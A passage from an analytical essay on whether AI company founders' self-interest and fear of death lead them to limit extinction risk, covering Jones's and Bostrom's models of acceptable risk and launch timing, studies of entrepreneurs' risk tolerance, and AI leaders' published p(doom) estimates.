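Safety spending creates the same problem when one company has to pay for it. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each American and about $340 billion to all of them. A founder who owns a tenth of the company bears about $100 million of the cost. On the figures above, the reduction in their own risk of death is worth between $180,000 and $12 million to them, so fear of death alone wouldn't make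 them pay. Jones's selfish Americans spend so much because they all contribute to the safety work and benefit from it.

A self-interested developer would accept more risk if the disaster came later. AI Impacts suggests that in many scenarios it would come decades after the decisions that led to it. If it strikes halfway through the developer's remaining life, and they enjoy the benefits until then, their threshold doubles, from 2% to 4% in the first example and from 33% to 67% in the second. A small child would lose far more of their life in the same disaster.

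Most developers care about other people to some extent, which brings their threshold closer to the public's. If the founder who would gain 50% cared about everyone else's lives, taken together, as much as their own, they would accept a risk of about 21% instead of 33%. If they cared ten times as much about everyone else as about themselves, they would accept about 6%, which is still three times the risk that the public would accept. If they cared 100 times as much, they would accept about 2.4%.

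Concern for later generations lowers the threshold further, at least when AI raises only consumption. When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. If the future counts as much as the present, the acceptable risk falls to zero, because the gamble risks an endless future for a limited gain. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk of at most 0.000001, especially if the planner is patient and expects fast growth. But many ordinary people don't give the distant future this much weight, so a developer who ignores it may be no more selfish than they are.

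### When waiting is dangerous too

The threshold formula assumes that refusing the gamble is safe, but people who wait may die of something else. A simple model of when to deploy superintelligence includes this risk. It assumes that each year of waiting carries a fixed risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, and that each year of safety work cuts the deployment risk by a fixed percentage. Deployment permanently removes the other dangers if the system works as intended, and otherwise kills everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of a successful deployment.

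Suppose the background risk is b per year, the deployment risk is r, and safety work reduces r by a fraction s each year. Waiting another year then lowers the deployment risk by s × r, but adds a b × (1 − r) chance of dying before a deployment that would have succeeded. These are equal when r = b/(s + b), which is the highest deployment risk worth taking. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, it is about 1%. Selfish people, or a government that cares only about its own survival, must also count dangers that would destroy them but leave the rest of humanity alive. If this raises their background risk to 1% a year, they should accept a deployment risk of up to about 9%.

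Any individual faces more danger than humanity as a whole, since whatever wipes out humanity would kill them too, and they could also die in a war or of a heart attack. This is as true of a nurse or a bus driver as it is of a developer, and if they thought only of themselves, they would all accept the same 9%. The conflict in this model is between people alive now and the long-term survival of the species.

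The 9% also rests on some doubtful assumptions. Most of a developer's background risk comes from illness and old age, which are a reason to deploy early only if AI can cure them. The model gives no value to the years people live while they wait, so a developer who waits 20 years and then dies of cancer does no better in it than one who dies today. The rate of safety progress is a guess. At 30% a year, the selfish threshold falls from 9% to about 3%, and at 1% a year it rises to 50%. The model also assumes that the developer chooses the date without a competitor who might deploy first.

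In the model, sharing a safety technique does some good even if it makes a selfish developer willing to deploy sooner, unless a law or treaty would have stopped the developer in the meantime. In that case, sharing the technique could increase the danger. Suppose the technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%. The developer then deploys at once, although humanity would be better off waiting until the risk was 1%. Without the technique, it would have waited just under three years and deployed at 9%.

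The danger is greater if developers can also choose how powerful a system to build. *Notes on risk compensation* argues that safety research lets a developer build a more powerful system at the same risk. If the developer's gains from capability have no ceiling, and they prefer life without AI to extinction, better safety research can lead them to take a larger total risk. If the gains have a ceiling, further safety work eventually reduces the risk. Airline pilots gain almost nothing by flying recklessly, so safer planes mostly mean fewer crashes per flight. Racing drivers are more likely to respond to safer cars by driving faster, because a little extra speed can win them the race.

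## Does the hope of a longer life make the gamble rational?

As discussed in the previous section, a very rich founder has little reason to risk death for more money. But AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, which could give founders decades or even centuries of extra life. Without such advances, they will die anyway. According to the survival argument, the wish to stay alive makes developers careful, but it could therefore also give them a reason to hurry.

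### Why people would risk more for years than for money

Jones adds longer lives to his model by supposing that AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If AI also raises growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29% when risk aversion (γ) is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

Most of the new threshold comes from the lower death rate. Jones gives each future year about 2% less weight than the year before. One percentage point accounts for the chance that the person has died by then, and the other is mainly because people care less about the distant future. At that rate, all the years ahead are worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life today. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5%, which makes them worth 1/0.015, or about 67. The gain, g, is therefore one third, and the threshold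 formula, g/(1 + g), gives 25%. If people didn't discount the future at all, doubling their lifespan would justify a risk of 50%.

The 25% figure doesn't depend on wealth, because an extra year of life, unlike extra money, doesn't lose its value as people get richer. The founder who spends 100 times the average would accept a risk of only one in 700 for unlimited wealth (with γ at 2), but one in four for a halved death rate. Jones's reason for expecting rich people to be cautious therefore applies only when the prize is money.

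Giving more weight to later generations lowered the acceptable risk when AI raised only consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, even with γ at 3. Later generations would live longer too, and Jones now discounts those extra years so little that their total value is enormous. The 90% depends on his choice of discount rate. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, he gets 50%.

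### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with severe heart disease might die during a bypass operation, but can expect to live only a few more months without one. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so forgoing superintelligence wouldn't keep people safe either.

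His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

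(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%.

The limit does not depend much on the 1,400-year figure. With 400 years instead, it would still be 90%. It would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40.

The model relies heavily on the assumption that each extra year of life is worth the same, however long a person has already lived. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Someone who thought 1,400 more years only twice as good as 40 would accept at most a 50% risk of death, and someone who thought them only 10% better would accept at most 9%. Whether the gamble is rational for a particular developer therefore depends on how much they value a very long life, which can't be determined from life expectancy.

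### How long would people wait?

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch (one in 40), that only one in 1,400 die each year after a successful launch, and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. People maximise their expected years of life if they launch once the risk has fallen to

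(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, and r is the rate of safety progress. This is nearly the same rule as in the deployment model of the previous section. The difference is that illness and old age now count among the dangers of waiting, because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure them.

If safety work removes half the risk each year, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 3%. If it removes 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, and if it removes only 1% a year, about 69%. The last threshold is high because waiting achieves little when safety work is slow, and people keep dying in the meantime.

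Bostrom then accounts for how much people value later years and how good life after superintelligence would be. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. In the basic model, the best wait before launching is a little over nine years. If people also care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait rises to about 11 years, because the distant centuries they hope to gain matter less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to under seven years.

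A better life after a successful launch would justify a shorter wait, but there is a limit. Even if that life were infinitely good, people in this example should wait as long as the risk was above 34%, because another year of safety work would raise their chance of reaching it by more than the delay would lower it.

The last complication is that extra years may lose value as they accumulate, which brings the best wait back up to 8.4 years. Bostrom takes the rate of decline from health economics. It is mild (0.26, on a scale similar to Jones's γ of 2 or 3 for money), and applying it to a life of 1,400 years is a big extrapolation. An appendix to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on the online forum LessWrong gives the waiting times with all these complications included. Some of those times are below.

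| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

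The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. At an initial risk of 20%, which most people would consider very high, the best wait is never much more than two years.

### Fast to capability, then a pause

Safety work may not proceed at a steady rate. Before a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers have to practise on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes that progress will be very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about a year after that, and then slower as the easier problems run out.

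With these assumptions, a pause is most useful just after the system is ready and before anyone deploys it widely. The best pause often lasts a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to have the system ready sooner than the world otherwise would, partly because safety work goes faster from then on.

In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly, with no launch date set in advance. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

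Even a selfish developer who accepts all of this has a reason to stop and check the system once it is built. But the company can pause only if it is far enough ahead of its competitors. Bostrom favours having the leading company use up its lead on safety work, and notes that leads are currently only a few months. A developer who races to build the system and then finds that competitors won't let them pause has followed only the first half of the advice, and could end up worse off.

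Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone should race. His analysis covers only people alive today, and he says that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It assumes that someone can choose the launch date, though in reality nobody controls it. A badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work into secret military projects. When a reader described the 97% as an acceptable risk, he replied that this would be misleading, because the simple model shows only that life expectancy would go up.

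### One executive's calculation

Bostrom's 2.5% death rate is an average for the whole world, and it spreads the deaths of old age evenly over people's lives. Most people who run AI companies are neither old nor ill, so waiting a year is much less dangerous for them.

A selfish person should wait a year if doing so reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly their own chance of dying that year. (The reduction can be slightly smaller, because the launch might have killed them anyway.) Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and another year of safety work would lower it to 19%. A 55-year-old man who launches today has an 80% chance of reaching the long life. If he waits, he has about a 99.2% chance of surviving the year and then an 81% chance of a successful launch, which gives him an 80.4% chance overall, so he should wait. An 80-year-old has only about a 94% chance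 of surviving the year, which lowers his overall chance to 76%, so he should launch today.

The next table uses rounded death rates for American men, and again starts from a 20% risk.

| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Smallest cut in risk that justifies waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | 0.3% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Aged 55 | 0.8% | 0.6 percentage points |
| Aged 80 | 6% | 5.1 percentage points |
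| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 2.1 percentage points |

A middle-aged executive therefore has a selfish reason to wait for quite small improvements in safety. Rich people also tend to live longer than average, so they lose even less by waiting. Bostrom's paper supports the survival argument on this point more than its reputation suggests. He agrees that people who are comfortable and secure should want a later launch than people who are old, sick or poor. He even worries that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group might postpone the launch again.

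But an executive who is willing to wait may still launch at a high risk. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the executive's chance of dying rises by about 8% a year, as it roughly does from middle age onward. Starting from a 20% risk, the 55-year-old would wait about six years and launch at a risk of about 11%. The 40-year-old would wait about 11 years and launch at about 6%. If safety work removed only 1% of the risk each year, the 55-year-old would launch immediately, at a 20% risk.

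These are the choices of someone who cares only about how long they live. A founder who also wants glory or profit would want to launch sooner, and Bostrom mentions both as reasons some people might.

### Consent and other people's lives

In the surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but with superintelligence a few developers would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom leaves the decision to a planner who adds up years of life and ignores what the people affected want. Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient who will then decide.

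In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent at all. He wouldn't insist on unanimity, but he wants the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. He expects that an average person, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question absurd.

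This is Häggström's guess, and he cites no survey. If he is right, most people's g is tiny and the gamble is irrational by their own standards. It could still be rational for a developer who badly wants to live for centuries. Such a developer would accept a far higher risk on everyone's behalf than the public would.

Häggström also complains that some of the calculations favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk of doom. This happens only in the simpler versions, and only when waiting would bring almost no safety progress. In the version behind the first table, people never launch at an 80% risk if there is no safety progress.

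Kulveit also pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This seems reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover people not yet born, whom he deliberately leaves out.

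Leaving out future people is striking because, as *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* notes, the argument that extinction is uniquely bad owes much to Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*. Häggström calls the restriction to living people a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom reach a reckless conclusion without having to defend it. Another commenter on LessWrong said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people in the far future. He had already told Kulveit that he wouldn't defend considering only living people as the right moral view overall, though it may be one part of a better one.

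A little concern for future people changes the results a great deal. One reader adapted the basic model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the earlier case, with a 50% initial risk and safety work that removes 10% of it each year, fully selfish people would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19%. People willing to give up that 10% could wait about 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. So developers don't have to be very altruistic to be much safer than Bostrom's numbers imply, as long as safety work keeps making progress and nobody else launches first.

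### Would the longer life arrive in time?

All these calculations assume that a successful launch would quickly bring cures for ageing to everyone. Bostrom notes that AI systems just short of superintelligence probably wouldn't reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach enough people. A superintelligence might be much faster but could face some of the same delays.

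Suppose the cure takes ten years after the launch. An 80-year-old, who seemed to have the best reason to hurry, would probably die before it arrived. For a 55-year-old, the delay makes the gamble a little less attractive, since he has roughly a one in nine chance of dying first. It also gives him more to lose by waiting, because a one-year postponement means he must survive another year in his mid-60s, when his chance of dying is about 1.7%. To justify waiting, he would then need safety work to cut the risk by about 1.4 percentage points a year instead of 0.6. That is still less than Bostrom's average person needs.

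Bostrom considers other ways to live longer, such as ordinary research on ageing, though several commenters thought he had neglected them. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people would still be alive by then. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and he describes progress so far as slow. A developer who is afraid of dying could make waiting safer by paying for medical research, which carries no risk of extinction.

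Other commenters argued that AI could do worse than kill people, for example by leaving most of them permanently at the mercy of whoever controlled it. This would make the gamble worse for the public than for the developers, who could expect to be among those in control and among the first to get any new treatment.

### Are AI leaders trying to outlive their own deaths?

If AI leaders were building superintelligence to save their own lives, the survival argument would be much weaker. Some writers suspect this, but there is little direct evidence for it. Altman has invested in research that aims to add ten healthy years to people's lives. He also joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains so that someone could later upload their minds to a computer. This suggests he would like to live longer, as many people would, but it doesn't show that he would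 accept a greater risk from AI to do so. His investment in ageing research could even make him more patient.

Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to press ahead. He thinks glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than strictly commercial incentives do, but he doesn't discuss whether Amodei hopes to extend his own life.

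## Are the founders of AI companies unusually tolerant of risk?

People who think AI is too dangerous can do something else, so those who start AI companies probably accept more risk than equally capable people who stayed away.

Suppose 100 people could each start a frontier AI company, and the highest risk of death they would accept ranges evenly from 0 to 20%, with an average of 10%. If they all put the risk of going ahead at 10%, half drop out, and the remaining 50 would accept an average risk of 15%. If they all put it at 18%, only ten remain, which is still enough to start ten companies, and they would accept an average of 19%. The greater the danger seems, the more tolerant of risk the remaining founders are.

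The same thing can happen after the companies are founded. If new evidence raises everyone's estimate from 10% to 18%, 40 of the 50 founders leave and the ten most tolerant stay. In reality, the 100 people would also disagree about the size of the risk, and those who thought it small would be more likely to stay.

A person can have a high threshold without being reckless. By the formula g/(1 + g), someone with a threshold of 15% expects success to make their life about 18% better, while someone with a threshold of 5% expects it to be about 5% better. The two might be equally afraid of dying. Selection therefore favours people who badly want to build superintelligence, as well as people who don't mind danger.

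*Making Sense of the Death Race* makes a similar argument about the people who already worried in 2015 that aligning superintelligence might be difficult in the way that launching rockets is difficult: "None of them founded OpenAI." But OpenAI's founders had heard of the danger. Shortly before he co-founded the company, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

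### What studies of entrepreneurs have found

Economists have long suspected that people who start businesses mind risk less than other people do. *Risk tolerance and entrepreneurship* (Hvide and Panos, 2014) tested this with Norwegian investment records, using share ownership as a sign of risk tolerance. Shareholders were about 50% more likely than others to start a firm later, but their firms had about 25% lower sales and a 15% lower return on assets than other founders' firms. This fits the theory that risk-tolerant people will start firms whose prospects more cautious people would reject.

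The working-paper version, Hvide and Panos (2013), covers about 397,000 men, of whom 6,307 became founders. Among shareholders, 2.9% started a firm, compared with 1.3% of the other men. The 50% figure is the gap that remained after adjusting for differences in wealth, income, education and other factors.

Shareholders might start more firms simply because their shares made them richer. The Harvard economist Chodorow-Reich reports that among Norwegian households with moderate financial wealth, a 20% increase in wealth from share returns made starting a firm about 20% more likely. But Hvide and Panos got similar results when they left out investors whose shares had done better than government bonds, so these gains probably don't explain the whole difference.

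Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, surveyed 999 people at shared offices for innovative companies in the Boston area and St. Louis. Founders were 22% to 41% more tolerant of risk than employees who had never filed a patent, depending on the measure. Hired chief executives and other leaders were 13% to 24% more tolerant than those employees.

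For two of the three measures, people described themselves. For the third, they chose between a $5 gift card and a lottery ticket for a $2,000 gift card. The ticket was worth only $2 on average, yet 59% of people who rated their appetite for risk at 7 out of 10 or lower took it, as did 71% of those who rated it higher. The gap between founders and hired leaders was smallest on this measure, which suggests that founders may exaggerate their boldness a little. The survey can't show whether bold people start companies or whether starting a company makes people bolder.

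Studies that use real money have found less evidence that entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk. *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) compared 910 Dutch entrepreneurs with 397 managers and 981 employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than the managers or employees did. But when they chose between a sure sum and a 50% chance of €300, they took no more risk than the managers, though both groups took more than the employees.

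The entrepreneurs differed from managers mainly in loss aversion, which is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. Losing €1 mattered as much to an average entrepreneur as gaining €1.11. The figure was €1.18 for managers and €1.23 for employees.

*Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) compared 700 entrepreneurs in China with 200 other people there and found no difference in how they handled ordinary gambles. But the entrepreneurs were more willing to enter a contest in which their reward depended on how well they did against others, perhaps because they were more confident of winning or enjoyed competing. Either trait would matter in a race to build superintelligence, even among founders who dislike risk as much as anyone.

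So founders in general are probably somewhat more tolerant of financial risk than employees, but not clearly more tolerant than managers. None of these studies was about founders of frontier AI companies. The average Norwegian start-up had assets of about €550,000 in its first year, and its owner had no reason to think the business might endanger lives.

### Losing money and losing one's life

A founder whose firm fails can get a job or start another firm, so willingness to risk that failure is weak evidence of willingness to risk death. Hvide and Panos assume that a person's attitude to risk is the same in different kinds of decision, but they call the assumption "debatable" and apply it only to decisions about shares and businesses.

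They also checked whether thrill-seeking could explain their results, using the size of a man's car engine relative to his car as a rough measure. Accounting for this measure did not change the link between owning shares and founding a firm. This hints that willingness to take business risks is separate from a taste for physical danger, although having a big engine doesn't prove that someone has that taste.

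In the Dutch experiment, the entrepreneurs' choices imply a γ of only 0 to 0.21, which fits Jones's suggestion that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. But the employees' choices imply 0.21 to 0.37, which is also low enough that, in his model, they would accept almost certain death in exchange for unlimited wealth. That is hard to believe of the average Dutch employee, so we can't infer from choices about a few hundred euros what risk of death a person would accept.

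Differences in loss aversion wouldn't separate founders from employees much either. Suppose that success would make a person's life 50% better, and that people are as loss-averse about their lives as they are about a few euros. The average entrepreneur would then accept up to a 31% risk of death, and the average employee up to 29%. The risk a person would accept depends far more on how much better they expect success to make their life than on this difference in loss aversion.

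### Why long shots pay

Even a cautious founder may be tempted to gamble when the payoff is winner-take-all, with all or most of it going to whoever comes first. Suppose a company's strongest rival will build a system that scores 98 on some test of capability. The company has a careful plan that is equally likely to produce any score from 80 to 100, so it averages 90 but beats the rival only 10% of the time. A bolder plan, equally likely to produce any score from 20 to 120, averages only 70 but wins 22% of the time.

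The careful plan would earn more if customers paid for each system in proportion to its score. But if the winner gets $100 billion and the loser gets nothing, the careful plan is worth $10 billion on average and the bold plan is worth $22 billion.

Now suppose the bold plan might also kill everyone, while the careful plan is safe. A selfish founder whose life would be 50% better after winning would choose the bold plan at any risk of death below about 5.4%. If paid by score instead, the same founder would reject the bold plan even if it were safe. A company comfortably ahead would also reject it. For example, if the rival's system scored only 82, the careful plan would win 90% of the time and the bold plan 38%.

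Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in many young companies, favour long shots for a different reason. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. If every company safely doubles the money, the fund ends up with $400 million. If each company instead has a 5% chance of returning 100 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, the fund ends up with $1 billion on average. But each founder has only one company, which has a 95% chance of failing in the second case. A cautious founder would prefer the safe plan, so the fund would rather back someone willing to take the risk.

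Kerr and colleagues found some sign that leaders whose companies had raised more than $250,000 from venture investors were more tolerant of risk than other leaders. The economists warn, though, that they may be seeing only the risk-takers whose companies survived.

The financial rewards for AI founders are already very large. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. Each of its seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $14 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, which draws on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. At a market value of $2 trillion, each stake would be worth $27 billion to $29 billion, Free Press Journal estimates in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*.

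How much risk a second $14 billion is worth again depends on γ. The founder who already spends 100 times the average should accept only about a 0.07% risk of death to double their spending if γ is 2, but about 6% if γ is 1.

Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges aren't legally binding, but if the founders kept them, each would have less than $6 billion left even at the $2 trillion valuation. The pledges make personal wealth a weaker motive, but they do less to reduce the attraction of power or glory, because donors can usually choose their causes and the founders will keep control of the company.

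Anthropic's founders started more than five years after OpenAI's, so the company's success also suggests that the AI business hasn't been winner-take-all so far. But in his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Founders who believe this about their own company have a reason to gamble even if the market isn't winner-take-all today.

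### What AI leaders say about the danger

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has come closest to saying that he accepts the danger. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he wondered aloud whether AI would be good or bad for humanity and said it would most likely be good. He said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, and Béchard (2025), in *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, both report these words.

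Musk's remark suggests that he sees some value in witnessing even a bad outcome, which would slightly raise the level of risk he would accept. But he didn't name that level or say that he was willing to die, and the remark could mean only that he would rather live in interesting times than miss them. He also called the speed of progress "a little terrifying". A week later, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had skipped the usual safety document for the model.

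A month before the launch, Musk had given another reason for going ahead. He said he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the film *Terminator* real, but then realised it was happening with or without him. He said he could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant." Someone who thinks this way could join in even with a very low tolerance for risk, because they don't believe staying out would make them safer.

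Other leaders have put numbers on the risk. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" as the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares such figures with those of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years.

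The comparison shows how unusual the AI industry is, but not how much risk anyone would accept. If Amodei thought that Anthropic's work gave him a 25% chance of dying, and went ahead for selfish reasons, he would have to expect success to make his life at least a third better. But he was describing the technology as a whole, and he might survive some of the disasters he had in mind.

Leaders may also say that the danger is great without feeling it. Before OpenAI existed, one of its future founders said that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that anyone who said this was probably not picturing their own friends dead, and that the joke was probably meant to sound visionary and unworried. If so, a person could appear to accept a terrible risk without having decided to take it.

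A few people may not see human extinction as purely a loss. The same supplement quotes an account of an argument between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page expected different kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. A founder who shared Page's view might still want to live, but would have one less reason to be careful.

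### Founders who started because they were worried

Selection can also bring in cautious people. Suppose someone with a threshold of 5% thinks there is a 12% chance that existing companies will kill everyone, and believes that founding a more careful company could set a better example and reduce the risk to 10%. That is still twice their threshold, but they have a reason to found the company because staying out would leave them facing the 12% risk.

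Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with its executives over how AI should be built, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*. Sutskever later left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. These decisions show strong confidence that the founders could do better than the people they left, but they are poor evidence that the founders were unusually tolerant of risk. Kerr and colleagues found that belief in one's own abilities was one of the traits that distinguished founders from employees.

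Founders who start out cautious still face the same competition as other founders. Mowshowitz reads the Anthropic filing as mentioning existential risk only briefly and saying that the company won't slow development on its own. He thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it looks like a normal company to investors. The founders may therefore be more careful than the filing suggests. They will be able to act on that caution, because Anthropic plans to give a company they control 50.1% of shareholder votes.

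## Do developers see the danger accurately?

Fear of death can restrain developers only if they think AI might kill them. Many say it might, and some have estimated the probability that AI ends in disaster, which people in the industry call "p(doom)".

At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios' *Amodei on AI*, 2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes this to include serious misuse of AI as well as threats to human existence. A year later, he no longer wanted to name a number. He told CNN that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do (International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*).

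In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance of AI killing all humans. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Hubinger's post. His estimate was about future systems, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the current risk low.

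Other estimates come from interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of frontier developers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, warns that the speakers aren't typical. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and many work on safety. The table also draws on Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) and Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own, and the rest is paraphrase.

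| Speaker | Date | Statement | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016 | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | None given | Interview |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | None given | Interview |
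| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | 2023 | "50/50 chance of doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Alexander |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | "Very low" if "we take the right paths", possibly higher than 10% if not | None given | International Business Times |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | "I personally think it is >10%" that AI kills all humans | "Within the next decade" | Zeteo |
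| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | September 2026 | "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction" | None given | Zeteo |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | "Meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "In the very near term" | Chivers |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Reported September 2026 | As high as 20% | None given | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least a 10% chance of extinction | None given | SMARTmania |
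| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About a 50% chance of extinction | None given | SMARTmania |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | Reported October 2026 | About an 80% chance that AI kills everyone | None given | Alexander |
| Yann LeCun, head of an AI company | Reported October 2026 | Isn't worried | None given | Alexander |

Only Hubinger gave both a number and a fixed period. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, slightly more than a 55-year-old American man's annual chance of dying from any cause.

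Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support these probability estimates. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove or disprove them. Both are right that a stated 10% is not a measurement, but developers act on what they believe, whether or not they have good grounds for it. Developers may also hold these beliefs loosely, which is a bigger problem for the survival argument, because someone who says 20% but could as easily have said 5% probably won't plan their life around either number.

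### What other researchers think

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them.

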